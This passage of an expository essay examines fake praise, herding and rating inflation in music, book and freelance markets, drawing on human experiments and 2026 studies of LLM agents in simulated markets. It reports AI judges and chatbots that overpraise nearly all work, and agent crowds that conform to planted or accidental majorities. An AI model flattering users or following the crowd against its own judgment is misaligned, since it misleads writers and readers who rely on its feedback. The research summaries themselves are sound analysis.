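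The petitions were an exception at first, because van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues report that extra signatures had no significant effect on the original 200. They then posted 400 new petitions that differed only in controlled ways, and the number of later signatures rose with the number they had added.

These results suggest that fake praise is less likely to create runaway hits than the Music Lab experiments alone might imply. They also suggest that praise is most powerful when a work has few other reviews. A first novel with no reviews has much more to gain from one glowing AI-written review than a novel with fifty does.

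### Bestseller lists and forgotten albums

These effects are harder to measure in real shops, where books make the bestseller list because they sell well. Sorensen (2007), in *Bestseller Lists and Product Variety*, addressed this problem by using errors in the *New York Times* list. The newspaper estimates sales from a survey of bookstores, and in 2001 and 2002 it left 109 hardcover fiction titles off the list in weeks when they had sold enough to qualify.

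Sorensen compared 44 books that first appeared on the bestseller list at ranks 13 to 15 with 75 books that should have had those ranks but were left off. Most books sell fewer copies each week after their release, but sales fell by 7.6% for the listed books and 22.7% for the omitted ones. A place on the list therefore seems to have raised that week's sales by about 19%. This difference could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.08), but a second analysis, which followed each book's own sales over time, also found a boost.

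In that analysis, the boost came almost entirely in a book's first week on the list. Shops discount and display bestsellers for as long as they stay on the list, so promotion can't easily explain a boost that fades so quickly. More likely, readers were responding to the news that a book was popular. That would also explain why the list had no discernible effect for established authors, since everybody already expects John Grisham's latest novel to be a bestseller. For the eleven debut authors who made the list, Sorensen's estimates imply about 57% more sales over the following year. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the Kickstarter finding that people who start with little gain the most.

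In the week that Oprah Winfrey chose a book for her television book club, its sales rose by about six times the previous week's total, while a first appearance on the bestseller list raised a book's sales by less than a tenth. Winfrey's choice was one person's verdict, like a critic's review, and it reached a huge audience at once. An AI system that recommended books to millions of people could have similar power if they trusted it as much as Winfrey's audience trusted her.

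The extra sales of bestsellers did not obviously come at the expense of other books. When romances joined the bestseller list, romances that never made it tended to sell better too, perhaps because fans came into the shop and bought several. Sorensen cautions that some lost sales would not show up in the data, because publishers avoid releasing a book alongside a blockbuster of the same kind.

Hendricks and Sorensen (2009), in *Information and the Skewness of Music Sales*, studied 355 recording artists active between 1993 and 2002. When an artist released a new album, sales of their older albums rose and stayed higher for many months, especially if the new album was a hit and the older one had not been. The older albums hadn't changed, so the simplest explanation is that more people had heard of the artist. The rise was also smaller in the artist's home city, where more people already knew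 of them.

In their model, an album's sales equal the number of potential buyers, multiplied by the share who discover the album and the share of those who like it. They estimate that nearly everyone discovers a major hit, but only 32% discover an album with median sales. The table shows their estimates for three debut albums.

| Debut album | Actual first-year sales | Estimated sales if all potential buyers had known of it |
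|---|---|---|
| Alanis Morissette, *Jagged Little Pill* | 8.2 million | 8.4 million |
| Coolio, *It Takes a Thief* | 802,000 | 2.1 million |
| Coal Chamber, *Coal Chamber* | 90,000 | 284,000 |

The top artist sold about 90 times as much as the median artist. With full information, the ratio would have been about 30, and in the model taste explains that remaining gap. In absolute terms, being little known reduced sales most for moderately successful artists. They probably also have the most to gain or lose from a misleading signal, since superstars are already well known and few people would buy the weakest albums even if they had heard of them.

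The figures depend on the model's assumptions and describe a time when most people discovered music on the radio and bought it in shops. Streaming lets people try an unfamiliar album at no extra cost, but they still have to know it exists.

### Why AI praise may work differently

Unlike a real music market, Music Lab had no radio, advertising or critics, and visitors couldn't share opinions. At least half of them downloaded nothing. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have many more products and much more marketing. They may be right, but critics and friends can also draw listeners to a good record that hasn't charted, and the experiment can't show which effect is larger.

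Appeal also differs from quality, because it measures what people chose from a list of names and kept after a single visit. This puts music that takes several hearings to enjoy at a disadvantage. When an influence world departed from the independent one, it was departing from people's first impressions, which may have been wrong.

The download counts in these worlds also accurately recorded what people had done. The next section covers another experiment, in which Salganik and Watts used false counts. An AI's praise for a song doesn't show that anybody has played it, and people may learn to discount such praise. None of these studies used AI-written reviews or scores, so they can't show how much people would discount AI feedback.

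The most important difference is that the field experiments gave only some works an advantage, while uniform flattery would give every work the same one. Krumme and colleagues' formula suggests that this would shrink the lead of popular songs. If one song has 150 downloads and another has 50, popularity favours the first by three to one. If the site added 100 false downloads to every song, the counts would be 250 and 150, a ratio of less than two to one. The ranking would stay the same, but visitors would have less reason to follow the crowd, and if the songs were shown in a grid, their choices would probably spread out more evenly.

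By this reasoning, perfectly uniform inflation would weaken cumulative advantage. False hits would have to come from uneven praise, such as the higher creativity scores that the AI judge described earlier gave to more detailed stories.

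## Do false signals last, and would AI judges correct them?

The first Music Lab experiments used true download counts, so they couldn't show what happens when a chart is wrong. Fifty glowing AI-written reviews might give a novel a head start, but its lead would fade if the readers it attracts dislike it and say so. False praise is only a nuisance if such leads fade within weeks, but lasting leads can change which writers earn a living.

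### A chart turned upside down

Salganik and Watts (2008) tested this in *Leading the Herd Astray*, with 12,207 participants and another menu of 48 songs. They let visitors build up real download counts and then compared three worlds. One kept its true counts. In the other two, they inverted the ranking by swapping the most popular song's count with the least popular song's, the second's with the 47th's, and so on. The site counted all later downloads accurately, so visitors could correct the false ranking by downloading the songs they liked.

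The very best songs recovered, but the false ranking had a lasting effect on most of the others. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the songs finished in exact order of appeal, and 0 would mean that their order was unrelated to appeal.

| | Unchanged world | Inverted world 1 | Inverted world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with appeal | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Total downloads | 2,898 | 2,197 | 2,160 |

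The false chart also cut total downloads by about a quarter, even though the songs were the same. Visitors probably spent their few plays on weak songs near the top and found little worth downloading. The model by Krumme and colleagues shows the same mechanism in reverse. When they simulated 100,000 plays with honest counts, downloads rose from about 39 to 51 per 100 plays, because the counts led more people to good songs.

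Inverting a chart is about the worst way to distort it. A flattering AI wouldn't systematically put the worst song first, so these losses are better evidence of what severe distortion can do than of what flattery would do.

### Why each band would still cheat

Salganik and Watts point out that a band gains by inflating its own download count, but that all the bands lose if many of them do it. In the unchanged world, the 48 songs were downloaded 2,898 times, or about 60 times each. Suppose, for illustration, that a band that secretly inflates its count gets a third more downloads, or 80. If every band does the same, their advantages cancel out, and if the market then shrinks as much as it did in the inverted worlds, each gets about 45. A band that stopped inflating its count at that point would get even fewer, so every band has a reason to inflate whatever the others do.

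The 45 is probably too low, because if every band inflated equally, the chart would still be in the right order. But the incentive to cheat doesn't depend on the size of the loss, and AI makes cheating easier because it can write fifty different reviews in a few minutes.

### When a false lead becomes permanent

Most false leads wear off eventually, argues van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. Suppose people choose between A and B, and most would pick B if they couldn't see what others had done. By accident or fraud, A has the early lead. A keeps it for good only if the process reaches a point where A is still ahead and

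chance that the next person picks A ≥ A's share of past picks

If option A has 80% of past picks and 85% of newcomers choose it, its share grows. If only 70% choose it, its share shrinks, so later newcomers see a weaker signal and fewer of them choose A. People can therefore follow the crowd a good deal without making its mistake permanent.

In van de Rijt's example, only 15% of people would prefer A on their own, but 95% of the first choosers happen to pick it. Later choosers compromise, picking A at a rate halfway between 15% and the share they see. Van de Rijt works out the first steps, and the table continues the calculation, assuming groups of equal size.

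| Group | A's share of past picks | Share of this group choosing A | A's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 45% | 65% |
| 4 | 65% | 40% | 59% |
| 5 | 59% | 37% | 54% |
| 6 | 54% | 35% | 51% |
| 7 | 51% | 33% | 49% |

Most newcomers choose B from the third group onwards, but A leads the chart of total sales until the seventh. A chart of this week's sales would reveal the mistake much sooner.

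Under this kind of compromise, A's share always falls towards 15%, but the fall can be extremely slow. If people gave the crowd 90% of the weight instead of half, the audience would have to grow to several thousand times its original size before B overtook A, which would take longer than any author could wait. A stays ahead forever only if people exaggerate the signal, for instance by treating a large majority as conclusive.

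### People usually resist enough

Van de Rijt checked the condition against older experiments in which researchers had given an undeserved lead to an option no better than the alternative. In every case, the next participants chose that option at a lower rate than its share of past picks.

| Experiment | Share of past picks | Share of next picks |
|---|---|---|
| Matching lines, everyone else wrong | 100% | 37% |
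| Matching lines, one other person right | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessing which urn a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| Wine with vinegar in it, praised by earlier tasters | 88% | 17% |
| Petition with over a million signatures against one with under 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Kickstarter project with four early donations against one with none | 100% | 89% |

The first two rows come from the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which actors gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant spoke. Under unanimous pressure, 63% of answers were still right, although the work is famous as proof that people conform. One person answering honestly almost removed the effect. One candid review among dozens of inflated ones might therefore do more good than its small share of the reviews would suggest, although a novel's merits are much less obvious than the length of a line.

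The Music Lab data also show correction. The inversion put the less appealing song ahead in 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, and in all 20 the more appealing song then gained ground. The song that had been most popular before the swap restarted at the bottom of a list that people had to scroll through. Later visitors still downloaded it more often than the song it had swapped with, by 75 to 74 in one inverted world and 99 to 58 in the other.

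Van de Rijt then split each of the 16 influence worlds from 2006 into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of them, popularity matched appeal more closely in the later half. The exception was a ranked-list world where a song that did not stand out elsewhere was more popular than the usual winner in both halves. When the songs were in a random grid, the correlations between popularity and appeal in the later half were 0.73 to 0.81, about the same as the 0.79 for an equally large sample of people who saw no counts. In the ranked list, they were mostly lower than in the grid, at 0.46 to 0.74, compared with 0.75 for people who saw no counts.

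These findings are compatible with those of Salganik and Watts, who measured how far the market was from reflecting appeal when the experiment stopped, while Van de Rijt measured which way it was moving. Which matters more depends on how long a work stays on sale. Most books sell fewer copies each week after release, so a debut that sells poorly in its first few months may never get the later readers who would have corrected the error. Van de Rijt accepts that a market can stay wrong long enough to cause serious gains and losses.

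The song market may have corrected itself because popularity affects only which songs people try, as in Krumme and colleagues' model. A false hit therefore gets extra plays, but it disappoints many listeners and earns fewer downloads than its position would suggest. This correction is weaker for books, because a bestseller list counts a sale even if the buyer soon stops reading.

### A head start of 93%

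None of the older experiments ran long enough for the correction to finish, so van de Rijt ran a new one on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The 5,068 participants chose between two options in seven cases, including wallpaper, modern art, music and imaginary presidential candidates. Without popularity counts, 31% to 41% chose the less popular option, A. Other participants saw counts that started with 100 to 138 invented picks for A and seven to nine for B, so A had about 93% of the invented picks.

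About half of the first 100 people chose A, fewer of the next 100 did, and later participants consistently preferred B. B took the overall lead in all seven cases. Over the whole experiment, the false initial counts raised A's share of real choices by at most about five percentage points in any of the seven cases. In two of them, A did slightly worse than when no counts were shown.

This is good evidence that a single burst of fake popularity wears off when people can easily compare the options. But there were only a little over a hundred false picks, and hundreds of real ones soon outnumbered them. AI praise might keep arriving. If a fifth of all visible picks in the earlier example were always fakes for A, A's share of real picks would settle at about 29% instead of 15%. If fakes made up more than about 26% of visible picks, A would stay at the top of the chart indefinitely, with only about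 a third of real people choosing it. A steady supply of false praise can therefore do lasting damage even if people resist it as well as they did in these experiments.

Van de Rijt's argument also assumes that people can still see and choose the unpopular option. In a smaller condition with 550 participants, each person could choose only from what two random predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same option, the site chose it automatically. Because A started at 93%, only about 13% of people would at first have had a choice. A locked in for two of the seven questions, the ones on presidential candidates and green ideas.

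Gatekeepers create this kind of restriction, because readers can rescue an underrated novel that is on sale but not a manuscript that every agent rejected. Van de Rijt likewise thinks that inferior works stay on top more often because exposure is limited than because people have a strong urge to copy others.

### A music market with AI visitors

AI systems could weaken the correction of false signals if they replaced some of the people who resist the crowd. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2006 Music Lab design with 168,480 AI agents from 13 models. Each agent was one run of a model with an invented persona that had an age, gender, country and two favourite genres.

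The researchers used an AI music generator to make 48 new songs, so that no model could have read about them. Each agent saw the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and said whether it would recommend each one. For every model, one independent world of 1,440 agents saw no recommendation counts. Eight worlds of 720 agents each saw the counts beside randomly ordered titles (weak influence), and another eight saw the titles ranked by count (strong influence). All the counts started at zero and were accurate, so the experiment tested whether accidental leads last among AI agents, not whether planted ones do.

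To measure how far recommendations moved from independent judgement, the researchers used a statistic called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is a song's share of recommendations in an influence world and qᵢ is its share in the independent world. If the shares are identical, D is zero. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

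These ratios exaggerate the difference, because D grows faster than the shift in shares. Suppose two songs each get half the recommendations when agents choose alone. If the split becomes 60 to 40, D is 0.020. If it becomes 80 to 20, the shift is three times as large, but D is 0.193, nearly ten times as large. On the Music Lab measure of unpredictability, which is easier to interpret, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were on average only modestly more unpredictable than people. The other models were more than twice as unpredictable as people.

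Hashemi and colleagues also compared each song's final popularity with its appeal in the independent world, and the first 30 visitors' choices with those of all later visitors.

| Correlation | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity and appeal, weak influence | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Popularity and appeal, strong influence | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| First 30 and later visitors, weak influence | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
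| First 30 and later visitors, strong influence | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The worst case was Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, under strong influence. Later choices had a correlation of 0.998 with those of the first 30 agents, but only 0.118 with the model's independent preferences. Later agents repeated whatever ranking the early ones happened to produce.

The reasoning models did much better. In the ranked list, their hits matched their independent taste more closely than people's hits matched theirs. This may be partly because copies of one model agree more with each other. Even without counts, the reasoning models' recommendations were much more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads (Gini coefficients of 0.53 and 0.19). That agreement would also help the first 30 agents' choices predict those of the rest, even without herding.

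### AI crowds corrected themselves less

Hashemi and colleagues used van de Rijt's test of self-correction, which compares the earlier and later halves of each world. Among people, the average correlation between popularity and appeal rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among AI agents, it rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

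An average near zero can reflect very different situations. For Gemma 3 4B, it would mean a chart unrelated to the model's own taste stayed that way. Even under strong influence, GPT-5's popularity shares correlated at 0.82 with its independent ones, so it had less to correct. Hashemi and colleagues also warn that correction might appear in longer runs, since each of their worlds ended after 720 agents.

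The herding persisted in two checks. Making the non-reasoning models' answers less random didn't weaken it; their average divergence rose from 1.62 to 1.75. Letting every agent read 12 songs instead of four reduced the average divergence across all 13 models from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell in every model. Reading more entries therefore helps an AI judge resist the crowd, but doesn't make the judge independent.

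Position in the list is another possible explanation, since people tend to click whatever comes first. But most of the models chose almost evenly from the whole list when it was in random order. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that some of the human herding in the ranked list was reluctance to scroll. If so, the gap between people and AI is larger than it looks.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, show how an AI crowd can get permanently stuck. They gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two opinions. One agent at a time saw what all the others supported and then chose a side. For nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing A nearly always fitted an S-shaped curve:

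P(A) = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

The current majority, m, ranges from −1, if everyone supports B, to 1, if everyone supports A. The model's own leaning towards A is h, and β is the strength of the majority's influence.

This curve can meet van de Rijt's condition for lock-in. Suppose the model leans slightly towards B (h = −0.1), but 95% of agents support A (m = 0.9). If β is 1.2, 87% of the next agents choose A, so its lead shrinks. If β is 2, 96% choose A and it stays ahead, even though only 40% would choose it in an evenly divided group.

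The researchers tested the theory by starting groups with about 95% of agents on the side that the model didn't favour. The theory correctly separated the pairs where that majority lasted from those where it collapsed. More than 60% of pairs could get stuck with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small version of Gemini and about 30% with a small version of GPT-5.

Most of these pairs were political, with a few everyday ones such as pizza or pasta, and the agents saw only the labels. A judge with a whole manuscript has more reason to hold its own opinion. But the pairs most likely to get stuck were those where the model had little preference of its own. Flattery could make this worse, because an AI judge that gives nearly every story a 9 has almost no preference between two of them, so a popularity count could easily determine which one it picks. Neither team tested whether more flattering models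 herd more.

### What happens when the lead is planted

*Leading the Herd Astray* has no exact AI counterpart. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Exploring the Choice Behavior of Large Language Models*. They built a question-and-answer site similar to Quora and had four models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, choose which questions to read. The researchers then gave the nine least popular questions 50 false views each and left the others at zero.

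The models chose the promoted questions much more often, and a few of these became very popular. The models also kept choosing most of their original favourites at high rates, much as the best songs recovered in the human market. But the models were only choosing what to read, and a false view count might have less effect on how they judge a question after reading it. The models are also old by current standards.

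*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in Asch-style tests, all the models conformed when other participants' answer was close to their own, but hardly at all when it was far away. Ten other participants usually had no more influence than five. If this holds for art, false popularity could make an AI judge reverse the order of two decent songs, but would probably not persuade it that a terrible song was good.

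A single peer who disagrees with a wrong answer helps some AI models less than it helps people. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) placed a model among seven peers and varied how many disagreed with the wrong answer. The smallest models gave the wrong answer 27.8% of the time when no peers disagreed and 29.2% when one did. Their error rate fell below 4% only when four of the seven disagreed. Large models gave the wrong answer 7.1% of the time with no dissenters, and their error rate fell with each one added.

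Whether the dissenter gives a reason also matters. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) found that one correct dissenter reduced conformity by 7.5 to 16 percentage points on two sets of factual questions, and traced the effect to what the dissenter said. Sounding confident made the models more suspicious. The study also found that most ways of making a model resist wrong peers made it less receptive to correct ones. An AI judge trained to ignore popularity would disregard false charts, but it would also lose the useful information in honest ones.

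### Would better models solve the problem?

More capable models herded less in Hashemi and colleagues' market. The rank correlation between a model's divergence and its score on a general index of AI ability was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. GPT-5 nearly matched people under strong influence. Every model in the study is older than today's best, so current models may well herd less than these did on average. Hashemi and colleagues expect improvement on simple tasks like this one, but they found that models that herded less did not reliably correct themselves.

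De Marzo and colleagues found the opposite trend. In all three model families where they compared sizes, the larger model tended to follow the majority more, though the effect was strong in only one. A likely explanation is that they switched reasoning off or set it to a minimum wherever a model offered it, and told agents to reply with only an opinion. Reasoning may do more than size to keep a model from following the majority. Soffer and colleagues' large models conformed less than small ones, but their questions had right answers, which give a capable model a firmer basis for resisting the majority than it would have when judging a song.

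The comparison with people is also rough. Music Lab's visitors heard the songs, sampled as many as they liked and kept their downloads, while the AI agents read lyrics of about 150 words and gained nothing from choosing well. The agents had less to judge by, since a wonderful song can have dull lyrics, and people might also follow the counts more closely if they had only the lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a human experiment with the same songs and tasks could settle how much of the difference is due to AI.

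Each population also consisted of copies of one model, and the personas' tastes may have varied less than real listeners' do. Asking a model to imagine a 23-year-old Canadian who likes metal doesn't make it hear music as that person would. A market with several models and many people would contain more disagreement, which should make accidental leads easier to overturn.

Self-correction in these experiments also means that the model returns to the choices it makes independently, which people may not like. The AI judge of short stories described earlier worked without seeing popularity counts, and its creativity rankings still had little relation to readers' rankings. A crowd of such judges could correct every accidental lead and still favor stories that readers would rank lower.

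## What happens to ratings when almost everything is praised?

One objection to worrying about uniform praise is that it leaves the ranking of works unchanged, as in the earlier example of the five stories. It therefore can't, by itself, steer a crowd towards any particular work.

Something close to a test of this happened in late 2019, when an online game store began prompting players for reviews. According to *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026), the prompt multiplied the odds of a positive review by about 2.3 on average, enough to take a game from 80% positive reviews to 90%. The effect was fairly even across games, with a multiplier of roughly 1.8 to 3.0 for about two thirds of them. Across 1,066 games, the rank correlation between players' and critics' scores was 0.42 before the change and 0.41 after.

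That comparison used only 50 reviews per game, so chance differences in who wrote them could hide small distortions that thousands of reviews would reveal. Still, a large rise in praise changed the ranking only slightly.

### A simple model of a rating

A simple model shows when the objection fails. Suppose a judge's rating of a story is

rating = a + b × quality + shared error + independent error

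Here a is how generous the judge is overall, and b is how much the rating rises when quality rises by one unit. The shared error is the same for every copy of the judge, while the independent error varies from one reading to the next. The model is an illustration with made-up numbers.

Inflation raises a. Readers who know that a judge adds two points to everything can subtract them and lose no information. They do lose information if a varies and they don't know its value for each rating. If half of all writers ask a chatbot to be kind, half ask it to be strict, and the kind version adds two points, a reader who can't tell the two apart faces what looks like extra error with a variance of 1.

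Compression lowers b, which shrinks the gaps between scores. This is also harmless if the errors shrink by the same factor, because multiplying every score by a constant would restore the original gaps. Compression makes ratings less informative if the errors stay the same size, or if rounding or a ceiling turns small differences into ties.

To put numbers on this, let quality have a variance of 1 and each error a variance of 0.5. If n copies of the judge rate each story and readers see the average, the share of the variance in quality that the average explains is

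b² / (b² + 0.5 + 0.5/n)

With b = 1, one judge explains 50% of the variance in quality, and 100 copies of that judge explain 1/1.505, or about 66%. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the share can't exceed 67%. A hundred judges with independent errors, each with a total variance of 1, would explain 1/1.01, or about 99%. The last column of the table gives the chance that the better of two random stories gets the higher average, assuming that quality and errors follow bell curves.

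| Who rates each story | b | Variance explained | Better story comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 100 copies of one judge | 1 | 66% | 80% |
| 100 independent judges | 1 | 99% | 97% |
| One judge | 0.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 100 copies of one judge | 0.2 | 7% | 59% |
| 100 independent judges | 0.2 | 80% | 85% |

With b = 0.2, one judge is slightly better than a coin toss. A hundred independent judges can still detect the signal, but a hundred copies of one judge can't. The kind-or-strict chatbot falls in between. With b = 1, the hidden difference in generosity cuts the share of variation one judge explains from 50% to 33%.

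The b = 0.2 case implies a correlation of about 0.20 between one judge's ratings and quality. That is close to the 0.23 correlation between the ratings of the AI short-story judge described earlier and readers' creativity rankings of the human-written stories. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because readers' rankings contain errors of their own, but they suggest that an AI judge's scores can carry very little information.

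### Why human ratings drift upwards

People inflate ratings even without AI. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied a large online labour market where employers rate freelancers from one to five stars. Over six years, the share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%, and the chance that two randomly chosen ratings were both perfect rose from 11% to 72%. Average ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which they had data.

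To check whether the freelancers had simply improved, the researchers trained a model on early comments to predict an employer's star rating from the written comment, then applied it to later ones. For comments from 2016, the model predicted an average of 4.25 stars, but employers gave 4.86. By this measure, lower standards explain about 68% of the rise. With a model trained on comments from a later period, the figure is 57%. Identical sentences, such as "good job", also came with more stars in 2015 than in 2008.

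Employers were more candid in private. Starting in 2013, the platform confidentially asked them whether they would hire the same freelancer again. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", yet fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or fewer. Of those who said "definitely not", 28% publicly gave four stars or more.

Filippas and colleagues think employers hold back because they don't want to harm freelancers or deal with their complaints. In their model, an employer hides bad work if

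h ≤ c × Δw

where h is the satisfaction of being honest, Δw is the pay that the freelancer would lose, and c is the share of that loss that the employer feels. Suppose half of all freelancers do good work 90% of the time and the other half do so 50% of the time, and employers pay according to the chance of good work. If every employer is honest, a freelancer's next job pays 0.76 after a good rating and 0.57 after a bad one. If nearly all employers give good ratings regardless, a good rating brings only 0.70. A bad one still brings 0.57, because nobody gives one without cause. Inflation devalues praise, but the rare piece of criticism remains as informative as ever.

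In March 2015 the platform began publishing the private scores. It updated each freelancer's average only after five new scores, so that freelancers couldn't tell which employer had given which score. The scores started rising anyway, while the tone of the written comments barely changed. At that rate, the average would reach the maximum in about seven years. Even when anonymity protects employers from angry freelancers, they can still feel guilty about giving low scores.

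Ratings can inflate more slowly than this. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) tested new rating scales in an online labour market and found no discernible inflation over 90 days. But clients who hired a great deal might rate a full point higher after giving 100 ratings.

Filippas and colleagues expect no such inflation in reviews of films and other products, because a viewer who pans a film has no relationship with its director. Their evidence therefore applies better to feedback between people who know each other, such as members of a writing group, than to public reviews of novels. The employers were candid when nobody else could see their answers, but chatbots overpraise even in private conversations, so privacy alone won't make AI feedback franker.

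### Have critics become more generous?

Professional critics are a better comparison for cultural markets, and the evidence that their scores have risen is mixed. The music newsletter Can't Get Much Higher analysed more than 22,000 album reviews that the website Pitchfork published between 1999 and 2021. The average score rose only from 6.8 to 7.2 out of 10, and the share of albums named "Best New Music" stayed between 3.5% and 5% a year.

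Extreme scores did become rarer. The newsletter lists eleven albums that got a perfect 10.0 on release, and nine of them came out by 2002, though Pitchfork published far more reviews later. Pixel Envy's *Yet Another Article Claiming Music Criticism Lost Its Edge, With a Twist* quotes the critic Kelefa Sanneh, who points out that Pitchfork has not given a 0.0 since 2007. This looks more like mild compression than inflation, but extreme scores were always too rare to show much about the rest.

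Wine critics may have relaxed their standards more. *Of Wines and Reviews* (2018) reports that perfect scores on the critic Robert Parker's scale rose from 17 in 2004 to 103 in 2013. Reviewing more wines could explain some of that increase.

Critics can also inflate an average by not reviewing work they dislike. In 2018 the social-science blog Data Colada looked at Metacritic, a website that averages critics' scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Only 59 of the 307 albums the blog counted from that year scored below 70. The blog attributes this to critics seldom publishing bad reviews, especially of unknown artists. For example, an album by Modern Studies, a fairly unknown band, averaged 86 from six reviews, while one by Beach House averaged 81 from 27.

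The blog proposed a crude correction. The most-reviewed album of the year had 30 reviews, so the blog topped up every other album to 30 by counting each missing review as a 70. This lowered Modern Studies to 73.2 and Beach House to 79.9. In every year from 2013 to 2018, the corrected scores matched the opinions of the blog's three-person album club better than the original scores did. Three friends are a tiny sample, but the result makes sense, because when nearly all published scores are good, the number of critics who chose to review an album is a clue to its quality.

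Silence from critics is an unfair clue to a band's quality, because critics never hear some good bands. AI feedback would remove that clue, because a chatbot comments on every song that anyone sends it.

### When audiences believe the praise

Praise can also lower a work's later ratings. Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey compared reader ratings on the website Goodreads for 32 winners of literary prizes such as the Booker and 32 shortlisted books that lost. In the two years after the prize, the winners' average rating fell by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, Dawn reports, while the runners-up kept their high ratings.

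To find the cause, the researchers used each reader's ratings of similar books to predict what that reader would think of the new one (Chicago Booth Review, 2014). Before the announcement, the predicted ratings for winners and losers were equal. Afterwards, they were lower for winners, which means that the prize had attracted people who don't usually like that sort of book. Sudden popularity also seemed to put readers off. Together, these two factors accounted for the whole effect.

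The winning books hadn't changed, but someone who compared the ratings two years later might conclude that the judges had picked the wrong ones.

Rossi and Schleef (2024), in *Quality Disclosures and Disappointment*, more carefully separated disappointment from the change of audience. They studied films with Oscar nominations between 1995 and 2019, using ratings from the recommendation site MovieLens. They used an algorithm to group users with similar tastes, then compared those who rated a film before its nomination with those who rated it afterwards. Those who rated it afterwards gave lower ratings, so the nomination itself seems to have raised expectations too far. The effect was strongest among people who had rated few films.

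The fall in ratings was also modest. HEC Paris' *When Oscar Nominations Make Audiences Harsher* (2026) reports average ratings of 3.84 before nomination and 3.70 after, and this raw fall includes the effect of a change in audience.

If AI reviews oversold a particular novel, its rating would probably fall as disappointed readers rated it. The lower rating would help later readers, but the author would already have sold the extra copies. Uniform praise should lower ratings less than prizes do, because it wouldn't single out any book and tempt readers away from what they normally like. Readers might still expect too much of every book for a while.

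### When audiences stop believing it

People may instead learn to ignore the praise. The best evidence on how that happens comes from job applications, where AI made cover letters look like more work than they were. This is an analogy, since the AI polished the letters rather than praising them.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied cover letters for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, scoring each from 0 to 18, mostly for how well it addressed the particular job. Before ChatGPT, a high score suggested that the applicant had made an effort, even though the average application took about a minute and a half. High scores also predicted whether the applicant would finish the job with a five-star rating. After ChatGPT's release, the average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5, and letters written with the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9, but high scores no longer predicted good work.

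The letters' scores varied more than before, with the standard deviation rising from 3.0 to 4.6, but the variation no longer reflected what employers cared about. Similarly, an AI judge could use the whole scale from 1 to 10 and still be useless to an editor.

Employers noticed. The table shows the cut in asking price that would help an applicant as much as a one-standard-deviation improvement in the letter or in the platform's reputation score.

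| Improvement | Before ChatGPT | After AI letters spread |
|---|---|---|
| More tailored letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Better reputation score | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which letters carry no information. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, partly because abler workers tended to charge more and had trouble justifying it without informative letters. Employers were about as well off as before, because they paid lower wages for worse workers. A publisher might fare worse, since a weak novel costs as much to print as a good one.

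Using data from the same site, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that employers adjusted quickly. The link between a tailored letter and a callback (a private chat with the applicant) fell by 52% after the AI tool arrived, and the decline began in the first month. The drop was 51% among employers who had recently hired someone and 29% among those who hadn't. Agents and editors, who regularly judge manuscripts, might therefore learn to discount AI praise faster than someone who buys two novels a year.

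Discounting also hurts people who did nothing to cause it. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and the link weakened by 70% for letters written with it and by 36% for letters written without it. If readers stop trusting glowing reviews, a novel that deserves them could lose out in the same way.

### Do established names gain?

When ratings stop separating good work from bad, readers have to rely on something else, most obviously the author's name. To see how strong this effect could be in the rating model, suppose that established authors' books are one unit better than newcomers' on average, with the same spread in both groups. A sensible reader starts from the author's record and adjusts for the rating.

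With one judge and b = 1, the reader gives the rating half the weight, so a newcomer's book has to be two units better than the average newcomer's to look as good as a typical book by an established author. With b = 0.2, the rating gets 4% of the weight, and the newcomer's book would have to be 26 units better. No book is that good, so newcomers would win only when errors in the rating happened to favor them.

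Freelance employers came to put more weight on reputation in Galdin and Silbert's data. Cui and colleagues found that the link between reputation and callbacks grew by 22%, and they suggest that this could favour established workers over newcomers. But the link between reputation and job offers hardly changed, and neither did overall hiring or wages. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, hiring shifted much less between workers with different visible records than between workers of different ability. The evidence that employers rely more on reputation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that newcomers lose work. A freelancer's reputation also comes from past employers' ratings, which can inflate as well.

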